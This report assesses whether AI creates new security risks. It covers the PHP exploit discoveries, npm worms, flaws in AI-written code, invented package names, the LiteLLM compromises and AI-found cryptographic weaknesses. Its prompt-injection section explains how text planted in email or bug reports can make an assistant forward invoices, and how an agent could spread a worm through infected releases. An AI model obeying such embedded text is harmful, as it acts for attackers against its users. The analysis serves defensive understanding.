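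In 2026 three groups found ways to exploit the problem within two weeks of one another. Calif began an audit on 30 July as part of an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to its restricted security models. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol and had its first result within days. On 11 August a Calif researcher reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. Wiz found its first PHP flaw on 19 August using GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and a tool of its own. By the next day it had taken over a test copy of Drupal, a system for running websites, and the day after that it took over one of WordPress. It reported its findings on 24 August.

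These discoveries support Stanley's doubts about embargoes, though less strongly than they may appear. At least two of the groups used the same model, and all three had access to advanced AI and skilled security researchers. The foundation had PHP scanned with Claude Mythos earlier in the year, and so many others had already audited PHP with AI that Calif expected to find nothing critical. Calif credits its success to asking the right questions, which it based on Esser's old findings.

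Repairing PHP took until October. The foundation made the first flaw its security staff's top priority from 11 August, and they eventually worked around the clock, including weekends. But according to Wiz's timeline, which Willison reproduces, PHP did not acknowledge Wiz's reports until 21 September, four weeks after they arrived. OpenAI, Wiz, Cloudflare and others helped to test the patches and prepare protections for websites. Krazit (2026) explains in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that they wanted to publish the flaws and patches together because AI could produce exploits so quickly.

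They had planned the release for 22 October. On the afternoon of 20 October, the CVE numbers of the two flaws began to circulate online with a wrong release time and an exaggerated severity score, but no technical details. That evening, PHP published its advance warning early and moved the release forward by a day. Calif then published a video of its exploit by mistake. It deleted the video, but copies spread, and the foundation says they helped others develop exploits faster. Daniel Scherzer pushed the release code at 6.30 am after four hours' sleep, according to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026).

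By then someone had already tried to use the flaws. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, three days before the leak. InfoQ reports that Amazon recorded an attempt at about that time, and Arghire's *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (2026) adds that several security companies saw attempts before the release. The earliest attackers may have found the flaws independently or learned of them from someone inside the embargo. Independent discovery would weaken the case for secrecy more, because better discipline can't prevent it.

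Mass exploitation attempts began shortly after the patches appeared. Cloudflare had started filtering out attack traffic at 3:02 UTC that morning, about eleven hours before the planned release time. Such filtering protects many websites at once, including those whose owners have not patched.

Governments and companies also took websites offline as a precaution. The closures disrupted government services in the United Kingdom, Finland and Japan, ABC News reports. Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, reports that certain Wikipedia services and the message board 4chan were also disrupted. Scribner (2026), in *Black October*, counted dozens of sites that went down briefly, amid a wider series of cyber incidents that month. The disruption from these voluntary closures is the only well-documented harm from the first two days.

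Scribner wrote on 22 October that many organisations had so far avoided massive real-world harm. Four weeks later, Slashdot's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026) described the flaws as widely exploited. No confirmed total of compromised servers or financial losses appears to have been public by early December. Any early total could be too low, because Wiz expected attackers to install hidden backdoors, which owners may not notice for months.

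The repair was also incomplete. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reported on 19 November that PHP had fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which had remained after the October patches. Server owners who had updated promptly had to update again. Many servers run outdated versions of PHP, some so old that they no longer receive patches.

### An old flaw and a new exploit

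The PHP case is easy to describe without mentioning AI. Volunteers and a few paid developers maintained code that most of the web relied on, as was true of OpenSSL before Heartbleed. They saw a warning sign but could not agree on a fix. Shipping any of their draft fixes in 2024 might have prevented the attack that Calif reported, although the second flaw might still have existed. The leak also came from people, as leaks did before AI.

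AI made a difference in developing the exploit. PHP's developers had suspected for two years that the flaw was dangerous and knew the code better than almost anyone, but they never found a way to attack it. Calif and Wiz each found one within days. The developers' failure supports Wiz's claim that the attack was near the limit of human ability, although Wiz sells security products and used its own AI tool in the search.

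The exploit was probably possible without AI, since Esser and two firms had attacked an earlier flaw of the same kind. But few people had both that skill and the time to spend on one suspicious bug. AI removed much of that limit, although Calif's success also depended on knowing what to ask. The resulting harm, a stranger running commands on somebody else's server, has existed since the first web servers.

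The team's decision in 2024 to work first on flaws with a clear impact was reasonable, because maintainers who don't have time to fix everything can sensibly postpone bugs that nobody can exploit. But Michael Leland of the security company Island told Sabin that "defenders have always relied on the gap between 'vulnerable' and 'exploitable'", and he thinks this gap is rapidly closing. Other projects have postponed repairs for the same reason, so maintainers who are already behind with new reports may also have to reopen old ones.

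## AI inside the software supply chain

AI is also becoming part of the software that other software depends on. Models write code that goes into products, suggest which packages to install, and answer requests inside other companies' services. A mistake or a break-in at any of these points can affect people who have never used an AI tool.

### How one stolen token spreads

Programmers get most open-source code from package registries, online collections that let them install a package and everything it depends on with one command. JavaScript programmers use npm, and Python programmers use PyPI. Anyone with an email address can publish a new package on either, and nobody reviews it first. To publish a new version of an existing package, a person or program must prove it has the maintainer's permission, usually with a token that works like a password.

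Many projects use a build system that automatically tests their code, turns it into a package and uploads it. The build system holds the tokens that authorize uploads. It also runs code from the packages the project depends on, so a malicious package can steal those tokens during a build. The attacker can then publish a malicious version of the project, which may steal more tokens from the projects that use it.

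In September 2025, a worm (a program that copies itself) called Shai-Hulud automated this cycle on npm. It searched each infected machine for GitHub tokens and keys to cloud services, sent them to the attacker and also posted them publicly. It then logged in to npm as the developer whose credentials it had stolen and spread from that account, according to NCSC New Zealand's *Widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025). CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) reports that the worm compromised more than 500 packages.

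AI played a small part in this, if any. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, judged with moderate confidence that a language model had written the malicious script, because it contained comments and emojis. But people also put those in code, and a competent programmer could have written the script without help. Using stolen tokens to log in and spread does not require a model either.

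Whether such a worm keeps spreading depends on how many other publishers each compromised publisher infects, on average, before someone removes the packages. If that average were 1.25, a number invented for illustration, the twentieth round of infection would reach about 87 publishers for each one at the start. If registries removed the packages fast enough to halve the average, the outbreak would die out after reaching fewer than three publishers, including the first.

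AI agents could raise that average, since they may install packages without asking. In The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026), security researcher Golan Myers imagines an agent on a maintainer's computer autonomously installing one compromised package. The attacker could then use that computer to infect the maintainer's own, much more popular package.

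Myers's colleagues at Bloom Security had found a flaw in npm's main remedy for stolen tokens. Since July 2025, maintainers have been able to set npm to trust a particular GitHub repository (a project's online folder), so they don't need a long-lived token that could be stolen. But until the first release, npm recorded only the repository's name, not its permanent number. If the owner renamed or deleted the repository, a stranger could claim the old name and publish the package. In October 2026 GitHub, which runs npm, made unused arrangements expire after 48 hours.

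Successors to Shai-Hulud have continued to appear in 2026. Unit 42 describes two campaigns in April, two more waves in May, and one in June that hit at least 32 packages published under a Red Hat name.

### Code that AI writes

In summer 2026 the Linux Foundation surveyed 308 people who work on security in companies and open-source projects. Of these, 60% said AI coding tools had increased the number of outside packages in their organisation's or project's code, while 16% said the tools had reduced it. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) also reports that 58% were shipping code faster than they could review it for security. Each added package brings updates to install, and 83% of practitioners worried about that work, but only 44% felt prepared for it. According to the Linux Foundation's *State of AI Impact on Software Security and Cybersecurity 2026* (2026),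 82% thought relying too much on AI was weakening developers' security skills.

The survey responses are opinions from people whose job is to look for security risks, and an employee of one of the survey's sponsors wrote the OpenSSF article. Many teams were behind on reviews before they had AI tools. The answer about outside packages is more useful because a team can count those packages.

The survey did not measure whether AI-written code has more flaws than human code. Few studies do, because most tests of AI code have no human code to compare it with, as *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) points out. Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Safety*, made such a comparison. They took 851 tasks from programming contests and collected 1,695 human solutions in C++, a language in which memory errors are common. Three freely downloadable models then wrote 7,223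 solutions to the same tasks, with no instructions about security. The researchers checked all the programs in several ways:

| Check | AI programs flagged | Human programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Running the program with tools that detect memory and arithmetic errors | 9.3% | 2.6% |
| Static analysis with cppcheck | 34–46%, depending on the model | 45% |
| Static analysis with clang-tidy | 28–34%, depending on the model | 59% |
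| Model checking, which searches many possible inputs for an error | 57% | 60% |

The percentages for running programs cover only programs that compiled, and those for model checking cover only programs on which the tool reached a verdict. Running a program gives the strongest evidence, because the error actually happens. After adjusting for code length and the share of tests passed, Mahmud and colleagues found that AI authorship multiplied the odds of such an error by 2.15 (95% confidence interval 1.52 to 3.03). That would raise the human rate of 2.6% to about 5.4%, so a large part of the raw difference has other causes.

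The adjusted figure may still be biased against the models. The contest had accepted all the human programs, while the AI programs included wrong answers, and the adjustment may not fully correct for this difference. The models tested, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 Coder, are also far behind the best models of late 2026. A similar comparison using the model checker gave AI code slightly better odds than human code.

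The evidence from real projects is less rigorous. *SWE-chat* (2026) found that "vibe-coded" changes, in which people leave the code to the agent, introduced flaws at about 3.8 times the rate of changes written by people alone. Changes on which people and agents collaborated had a rate much closer to the human one. But the study counted flaws with a static analysis tool, and in the contest study the results from such tools did not match what happened when the programs ran. People may also vibe-code the projects they care least about, which could explain some of the difference.

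Newer models are not obviously better at writing secure code. The security company Veracode gives models programming tasks that can be solved safely or unsafely, without mentioning security. Its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) puts the average pass rate at 56%, with GPT-5.5 best at 68%. The average was 55% in the first of four rounds, according to Constantin's *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (2026). *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) cites an early study of GitHub's Copilot assistant that found flaws in roughly 40% of its answers to security-relevant tasks. The two tests differ too much to show a trend, and Veracode sells tools for checking code, but a 44% failure rate years later does not suggest rapid progress.

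Coding agents can write vulnerable code even though models are now good at finding flaws in other people's code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) offers a partial explanation. It tested frontier agents on 96 web-server tasks and 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects, varying only whether the surrounding code was safe. The agents copied flaws from the existing code, and no prompt fully prevented it. Yet when asked to review what they had written, they often recognised the flaws and attributed them to the code they had copied.

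So the models can apparently spot many of these flaws, but only check for them when asked. A second pass by the same model might cheaply remove many of them. Without that pass, the amount of code matters as much as the flaw rate. Constantin reports that AI now writes roughly half of all committed code. If AI made mistakes as often as people but let a team write three times as much code, the same number of reviewers would have three times as many flaws to find.

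### Packages that do not exist

Models sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist. An attacker can ask a model many programming questions, collect the nonexistent package names in its answers and register malicious packages under them. When a developer asks a similar question, the model may suggest the same name, and the install command will then download the attacker's package. Security researchers call this slopsquatting, after typosquatting, the much older trick of registering misspelled versions of popular names.

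*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, with about 40,000 questions each. The share of packages they mentioned that did not exist when the models answered ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. In 2024, the average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for openly available ones. The only open model in the new test, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.8%, so open models may have caught up, but the rate for the best commercial models has barely changed. The test does not cover the strongest models of late 2026.

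All five models had 104 invented names in common. An attacker who registered one of them could reach customers of four AI companies at once, and Churilov estimates that collecting names on this scale costs only about $1,160. Few attackers seem to do this, however. People registered about 1% of the invented names within six months, not necessarily for attacks, and the rate was no higher for names that had accidentally been public throughout. Still, at least 23 of the invented names had hosted malware in the past, and someone registered another with malware after the experiment.

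About 3% of the models' answers contained an invented package. If someone registers 1% of those names within six months, roughly 3 answers in 10,000 would send a developer to a package that did not exist when the model suggested it. The risk to one developer is small, but a tool that answers a million such questions a day would give about 300 of these answers daily. The rate could be higher if attackers register the names that models invent most often.

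Models do far worse with the addresses of recent GitHub projects, which consist of an owner's name and a project's name. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) tested six models and found that they invented addresses 92.4% of the time for projects published in 2025, compared with 0.9% for projects from before 2019. In 26 of the 60 combinations of model and recent project, one wrong address made up more than half of the answers, so an attacker could control the address given in most answers by registering a single name.

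An agent can check that a package or project exists before downloading it. This catches made-up names that nobody has registered, but it fails once an attacker has registered the name. A better check is whether the package has a history, such as years of releases and many users.

### LiteLLM and the companies behind the models

LiteLLM is an open-source program that lets developers use more than 100 AI models through one interface. It had been downloaded over 480 million times when attackers first compromised it in March 2026, according to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*. The attackers got in through Trivy, a tool that scans software for known flaws. LiteLLM's build system always installed the newest version of Trivy without checking it, so it installed a malicious version that the attackers had published. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across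 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the LiteLLM compromise may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations.

The second compromise, in October, began on 27 May, when a LiteLLM employee mistakenly published a file containing the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. The company noticed and removed the file, but never cancelled the key. The agents on this system proposed changes to code on GitHub, so the system held a GitHub token. Wang (2026) explains in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that this token belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub account and had all of the owner's permissions, far more than the agents needed.

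An attacker used the key on 10 October to take the owner's token, and then stole two engineers' tokens. On 21 October the attacker tried to point the release system at a malicious copy of LiteLLM. That change needed an approval the attacker could not get, so they used the owner's token to switch off the restriction. A release also normally required approval from an account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office. But the company had relaxed this rule that week to get fixes out faster, and any two engineers could approve a release, so the attacker could approve one with the two engineers' tokens.

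LiteLLM later admitted that its own pipeline then "built, signed and published" the malicious version. A signature shows where a package came from, and this one did come from LiteLLM, just as the tainted Orion updates came from SolarWinds.

According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), the package appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC, an outside researcher reported it at 12:06, and PyPI blocked it at 13:23. By then users and automated systems had downloaded it about 49,000 times, or roughly eight times a second. It stole credentials every time Python started on the machine, even for programs that did not use LiteLLM. Martin's *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (2026) reports that within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI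 models they gave access to. Criminals use stolen accounts to run AI models at the victim's expense. By 26 October no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* attributes attacks on LiteLLM to "the same old supply chain crowbars". The October case fits that description well. Cancelling the key or limiting the token would have stopped it, whatever the token was for. AI affected what was worth stealing and why the system held such a powerful token.

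Trend Micro also advises companies not to install new versions on the day they appear. Waiting a day would have avoided the October release. But waiting also leaves known flaws unpatched, and an attacker can build an exploit within hours of a patch's release. A company can reduce this risk by delaying only routine updates and installing urgent security fixes at once, provided it can tell a real fix from a malicious release disguised as one.

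LiteLLM connects software to models run by other companies, and only a few companies run the most capable ones. Each company's customers share a dependency, much like customers of one cloud region. On 11 December 2024, ChatGPT and the interface other businesses use to access OpenAI's models were down or badly degraded for more than four hours. OpenAI attributed the outage to new monitoring software that overloaded the system managing its servers. Engineers needed that system to remove the software, so recovery was slow for much the same reason as in Amazon's Virginia outage.

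Customers can prepare for an outage by arranging to switch to another company's model, and LiteLLM makes switching easier. But LiteLLM then becomes a shared component itself, and it holds the keys to several providers. *Cybersecurity Risks and Artificial Intelligence* (Uthoff, 2026) warns that the compromise of one trusted platform could cascade across several sectors. LiteLLM's two compromises show that such a platform can expose thousands of organisations, though neither is known to have caused such a cascade.

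### Text that a model obeys

Prompt injection occurs when an AI model treats text it was only meant to read as an instruction. For example, if someone asks an AI assistant to summarise their email and one message contains the sentence "forward the last ten invoices to this address", the assistant might forward them. The text can be in anything the model reads, including a web page, a bug report or the description of a software package. OpenSSF reports that 90% of security experts in the Linux Foundation survey were concerned about prompt injection.

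It closely resembles SQL injection, a flaw programmers have known about since the 1990s. Websites use the language SQL to send commands to their databases. If a site builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types, a visitor can add their own commands by typing a quotation mark followed by SQL. Such flaws still occur. In *Security Update*, Dholakia and Jaffer describe one from 2026 in the part of LiteLLM that checks its users' keys.

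Prompt injection is arguably an old problem, because programmers have repeatedly let data act as commands, and not only in SQL. In Log4Shell, text that Log4j should only have recorded made it fetch and run a program. Each time, it has helped to assume that an attacker may gain control of the part that reads outside text, and to give that part little power. For example, an assistant that can read email but not send it cannot forward invoices. On this view, prompt injection seems new mainly because companies connected models to email, files and payment systems without taking this precaution.

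The case for calling prompt injection a new risk begins with the difficulty of fixing it. A programmer can fix SQL injection completely by sending the database the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as commands. LiteLLM fixed its flaw in the next release. A language model receives its instructions and its data as one sequence of tokens, and it has to interpret all of them to be useful. Developers can mark some of the text as data and train the model not to follow instructions in it, but that only makes the model less likely to follow them. Sometimes the model should follow them, as when a user asks an agent to carry out the steps in a document.

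An unreliable defence is much weaker against an attacker than against accidents. If it stops 99% of injected texts and an attacker can try 100 different ones, at least one will get through about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), assuming the attempts are independent. The attacker can also write the texts in plain language, so a filter has no quotation mark or other telltale symbol to look for.

Prompt injection has a precedent in fraudulent emails, which have long persuaded employees to send money to strangers. But those emails trick people, and companies bought software partly because it did not follow instructions in a stranger's message.

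### Which of these are new

The four tests are whether the harm would have happened without AI, whether it breaks a measured trend, whether AI removed a limit on attackers, and whether an old defence has stopped working.

| Change | Without AI? | Break in a trend? | Limit on attackers removed? | Defence no longer working? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written code | Yes, but with less code to review | Not shown | No | Review, where it can't keep up |
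| Invented package names | Similar attacks, through misspelled names | No | Slightly | No |
| LiteLLM compromise | Yes, with a different tool | No | No | No |
| Reliance on a few AI companies | Similar outages in cloud services | Not shown | No | No |
| Prompt injection | Not in this form | No earlier figures | Yes, the need to write code | Complete separation of data from commands |

Prompt injection is the strongest candidate for a new risk. The harm can be ordinary, such as a stolen invoice, but the underlying flaw has no complete fix of the kind programmers use against SQL injection. Limiting what an assistant can do still works as a defense, but it also makes the assistant much less useful.

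AI-written code mostly amplifies existing risks, though there may be a threshold effect once a team ships more code than it can review. The survey suggests that more than half of teams think they have passed that point, but it doesn't show how many had passed it before they used AI.

Invented package names are harder to classify as a new or amplified risk than the table suggests. Misspellings are also predictable, and attackers have exploited them for over a decade. But a model can give the same wrong name to everyone who asks, while a typing error is one person's mistake. Few invented names have been registered so far, so the risk is minor, and registries could reduce it further by blocking the names that many models invent.

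The changes could also combine to produce a worm. An agent with a publishing token might read a malicious instruction in a bug report and release an infected version of its own project. Other agents could then install that version and read the same instruction. The worm would spread much as Shai-Hulud did, but it could start without anyone stealing a password or installing a bad package. Requiring a person to approve each release would stop it, unless someone relaxed that rule to publish fixes faster.

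## Hardware and encryption, which take years to replace

A software maker can publish a fix within days of learning about a flaw, but replacing chips takes years. Changing an encryption method is also slow, because the computers at both ends of a connection must support the new one. If someone finds a weakness in a chip or an encryption method, the systems that use it stay exposed until it is replaced.

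If a company replaces a fifth of its devices each year and only new hardware removes a flaw, the average device stays exposed for two and a half years. That is about thirty times the exposure of a device patched after 30 days, so one such flaw can do as much harm as many flaws that can be patched.

### A few factories

A few companies make the chips that everyone else needs. TrendForce, a market research firm, estimated that the Taiwanese company TSMC earned about 71% of the revenue from making chips to other firms' designs in the third quarter of 2025. Samsung came second with about 7%. All makers of the most advanced chips rely on one Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print the finest patterns. Memory is almost as concentrated. In the same quarter, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron together took over 90% of the revenue from DRAM, the working memory in phones, computers and servers.

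In October 2011, floods closed factories in Thailand, which made roughly 40% of the world's hard disks. Worldwide shipments fell by nearly 30% in the last three months of that year, and prices stayed high for well over a year.

The chip shortage of 2021 began with cancelled orders. Carmakers cut their chip orders when sales collapsed in early 2020, and chipmakers sold the capacity to companies that made laptops and other electronics. When car sales recovered, little capacity was left, and a fire at a Japanese chip plant made the shortage worse. AlixPartners, a consultancy, estimated that carmakers would build 7.7 million fewer vehicles in 2021 and lose $210 billion in revenue, often for lack of chips that cost a few dollars.

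### AI's demand for memory

AI data centres are now reducing the supply for other buyers in much the same way. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked DRAM chips. Making it takes about three times as much factory capacity as making the same amount of ordinary memory, so each order for an AI data centre displaces a larger amount of memory for phones and computers.

The market researcher IDC estimated in December 2026 that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of available memory capacity. According to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026), IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise about 29% in 2026, while shipments of phones and PCs each fall about 14% and then fall again in 2027. IDC also expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, a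 third of the 533 million shipped in 2025.

The main security effect is that people keep old devices longer. If every new PC replaced an old one and shipments stayed 14% lower, a five-year replacement cycle would stretch to 5.8 years. That matters most for devices whose makers have stopped issuing updates, since any flaw found later stays unfixed until the owner discards the device. Buyers of cheap phones are probably the most affected, because the longest update promises usually come with expensive models.

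No one seems to have measured how many attacks this delay has made possible. The shortage may also ease by itself. The 2021 shortage gave way to a glut of many kinds of chip, and high prices pay for new factories, though these take years to build.

### Flaws that no update can remove

The best-known hardware flaws, Spectre and Meltdown, became public in January 2018. To save time, a modern processor predicts which instructions will come next and starts running them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but any data it fetched stays in the cache, a small, fast store of recently used data. An attacker can make the processor fetch one of 256 memory locations, depending on the value of a secret byte, and then work out the byte by timing which location is fastest to read.

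Meltdown let an ordinary program read the operating system's memory on most Intel processors. Developers could block it by hiding that memory from programs, which slowed some tasks. Spectre tricked other programs into leaking their data and affected nearly every fast processor on the market. Software makers could protect the most exposed programs, but Spectre has no single fix because it exploits the processor's guesses about what a program will do next, and that guessing is a large part of what makes processors fast. Researchers have kept finding variants.

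Several groups independently found these flaws in 2017, after chipmakers had sold processors of this kind for two decades. No large attack using either flaw has become public. Attackers had easier ways to break into systems, and software could mitigate much of the problem.

Some flaws cannot be patched at all. In 2019 a researcher published checkm8, an exploit for the first code that an iPhone runs when it starts. That code is in read-only memory, so Apple could not change it on the hundreds of millions of phones it had sold, from the 4S to the X. An attacker needed physical access to the phone, which limited the harm. Many more devices, such as old routers, cameras and factory controllers, cannot be patched in practice because the manufacturer has closed or stopped supporting them.

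Some evidence suggests that AI will expose more of these flaws. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview, which can search closed-source programs, found flaws in firmware (the software built into a device) that gave full control of smartphones. But phone makers can usually update firmware, and this result does not show that a model can find a new flaw like Spectre in the chip itself. That requires knowledge of designs that chipmakers keep secret.

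The memory shortage would not have happened without AI, but it arose in the same way as earlier shortages, when demand exceeded what a few factories could make. The expected fall in shipments is smaller than the fall in hard disk shipments in 2011, though it affects more kinds of device. The shortage removes no limit on attackers, and it weakens one defence, the routine replacement of old machines, without making it useless. It therefore amplifies an existing risk, because of how much hardware AI companies buy and regardless of what their models can do. For flaws in devices, AI may remove a limit on attackers, which is that few people can reverse-engineer firmware, but there is no sign yet of a break in a trend or of a defence that has failed.

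### One assumption under many systems

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key even if someone is listening. It relies on calculations that are easy to do and, as far as anyone knows, impractical to reverse. In RSA, the oldest widely used system, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is hard. In elliptic-curve cryptography, a computer starts from a known point on a curve, adds it to itself a secret number of times and publishes the result. An eavesdropper would have to work out the secret number from that result.

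The same mathematics supports digital signatures, which let a computer check who issued a website's certificate or a software update. No one has proved that these calculations are hard to reverse. Cryptographers trust them because many capable people have tried to reverse them and failed. A mathematical shortcut would affect every program that relies on these calculations, however well written, whereas a flaw like Heartbleed is in one program, and others that do the same job may be safe.

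SIKE was an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers, which could break both RSA and elliptic-curve encryption if anyone built a large enough one. It relied on the difficulty of finding a path between two elliptic curves, and its basic design had survived public scrutiny since 2011. In July 2022 the US standards agency, NIST, kept it under consideration for a future standard. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (2022). Their program broke the smallest version of SIKE in 62 minutes on one core of an ordinary processor, and the largest in under a day.

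SIKE required its users to publish extra points on the curves. Castryck and Decru used those points, together with a theorem from 1997, to find the secret path. The general problem of finding a path between curves is still hard. The damage was small because hardly anyone relied on SIKE yet. If the attack had come after ten years of adoption, it would have exposed a large share of the world's messages to anyone with a laptop.

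Encryption standards take a long time to change. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin recalls that RSA dates from 1978, but the NSA, the US electronic intelligence agency, did not urge a move to elliptic curves until 2005. A decade later, the NSA told organisations that had not yet moved to save their money and wait for quantum-resistant methods. NIST published the first standards for those methods in 2024. Britain's NCSC wants the highest-priority systems to adopt them by the end of 2030.

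The mathematician Michele Mosca has a rule for whether that is soon enough. Let x be the number of years a message must stay secret, y the years the switch will take, and z the years until someone can break the old method. If x + y is greater than z, some messages will become readable while they still need to be secret, because an eavesdropper can record them now and decrypt them later. With x = 10, y = 5 and z = 12, the messages sent in the last three years before the switch are at risk. A sudden discovery can cut z to zero, which exposes every recorded message that still needs to be secret, and a patch can't protect messages that have already been recorded.

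Few people have secrets they need to keep that long. Bellovin notes that the NSA wants to keep some for 75 years or more, but he is not very concerned about who reads his Amazon purchase history by then. Some of the move to post-quantum encryption can also happen quickly, because a few companies control much of the software at both ends of internet connections. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of UK internet traffic (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

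Digital signatures are harder to replace. An attacker who can forge the old kind can fool any computer that still accepts it, even if every legitimate website has switched. The last device to change can therefore delay everyone else.

### Anthropic's lattice papers

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the basis of the main post-quantum standards. An unreleased Claude model found the results. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems.

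Lattice systems hide a secret in equations that are slightly wrong. Suppose the secret is two numbers, x and y, and the public key contains statements such as "3x + 5y is about 12". If the equations were exact, anyone could solve them with school algebra. With small random errors and hundreds of unknowns, nobody knows a practical way to solve them. NIST's two main standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use structured lattices, in which a few numbers generate many equations by a fixed pattern. This makes keys smaller, but the pattern gives an attacker something to exploit, much as the extra points did in SIKE.

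Anthropic's attack uses a quantum computer to exploit the pattern. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, so the work grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than cryptographers had believed possible. If we ignore constants, such an attack on a problem of size n takes about n^(log₂ n) steps. Doubling n from 256 to 512 increases the work from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹ steps, whereas an attack that takes 2ⁿ steps would go from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹².

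The constants make the attack infeasible in practice for now. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, had the results for two weeks before they became public. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Those versions were designed to be about as hard to break as guessing a 128-bit key, which takes at most 2¹²⁸ guesses, so the new attack needs far more work than the older ones. The stronger versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA add more components but keep n fixed at 256, so they don't give the new attack the advantage it would have at larger n.

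The panel expects the attack to improve soon, but it does not know whether improvements will ever make the standards easier to break. It recommends continuing the switch from RSA and elliptic curves, because a quantum computer would need far fewer resources to break those. It also recommends using the strongest version an application can support, along with hybrids, which combine two methods so that an attacker has to break both. Anthropic found no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured ones. The panel takes this as meaningful evidence in favour of unstructured lattices.

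NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards. It asked organisations to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, starting with high-risk systems. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) describes the attack as theoretical.

### The discoveries nobody has published

A more urgent warning came on 2 December, when the White House's cyber office (ONCD), the NSA and CISA announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They added that these did not present an "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their switch to new encryption immediately. Eight technology companies supported the call. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption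 Threat* (Paoletto) reports that Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher, said such a warning from the NSA was quite rare.

According to Martin, Whitehouse told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice papers. He did not expect criminals to be able to use it. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) then said on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, have always existed and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies now plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

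None of them has named the affected algorithms or said what resources an attack would take, and Whitehouse would not say whether it would need a quantum computer. More specific claims about the attack are inference or hearsay.

Most of the inference starts from guidance in which the NSA asks operators to look for certain methods. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda noticed that the NSA's list includes the most common elliptic curves, which use 256-bit numbers, but not larger curves or RSA. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concludes that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He thinks the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a quantum attack would be a significant threat only if someone had also made great progress in building quantum computers, and the NSA mentioned no such progress.

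The list could have an innocent explanation, since the NSA's approved algorithms already excluded P-256, one of these curves, years before the warning. But they also exclude RSA with 2,048-bit keys, which the NSA still allows where old systems need it. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, thinks the NSA may simply know of no old system that needs P-256. He finds a weakness in P-256 more likely because browser makers Google and Mozilla also announced that they would move away from it. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, adds that a reliable source told him P-256 was broken, though he did not know the details.

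Cryptographers may call an algorithm "broken" merely because an attack takes less work than expected. The table shows how widely such attacks vary in difficulty, assuming an attacker with a million machines that each perform a trillion steps a second.

| Steps to break | Comparable to | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2¹²⁸ | P-256 as NIST had rated it | 11 trillion years |
| 2¹¹² | RSA with 2,048-bit keys | 160 million years |
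| 2⁸⁰ | RSA with 1,024-bit keys | Two weeks |

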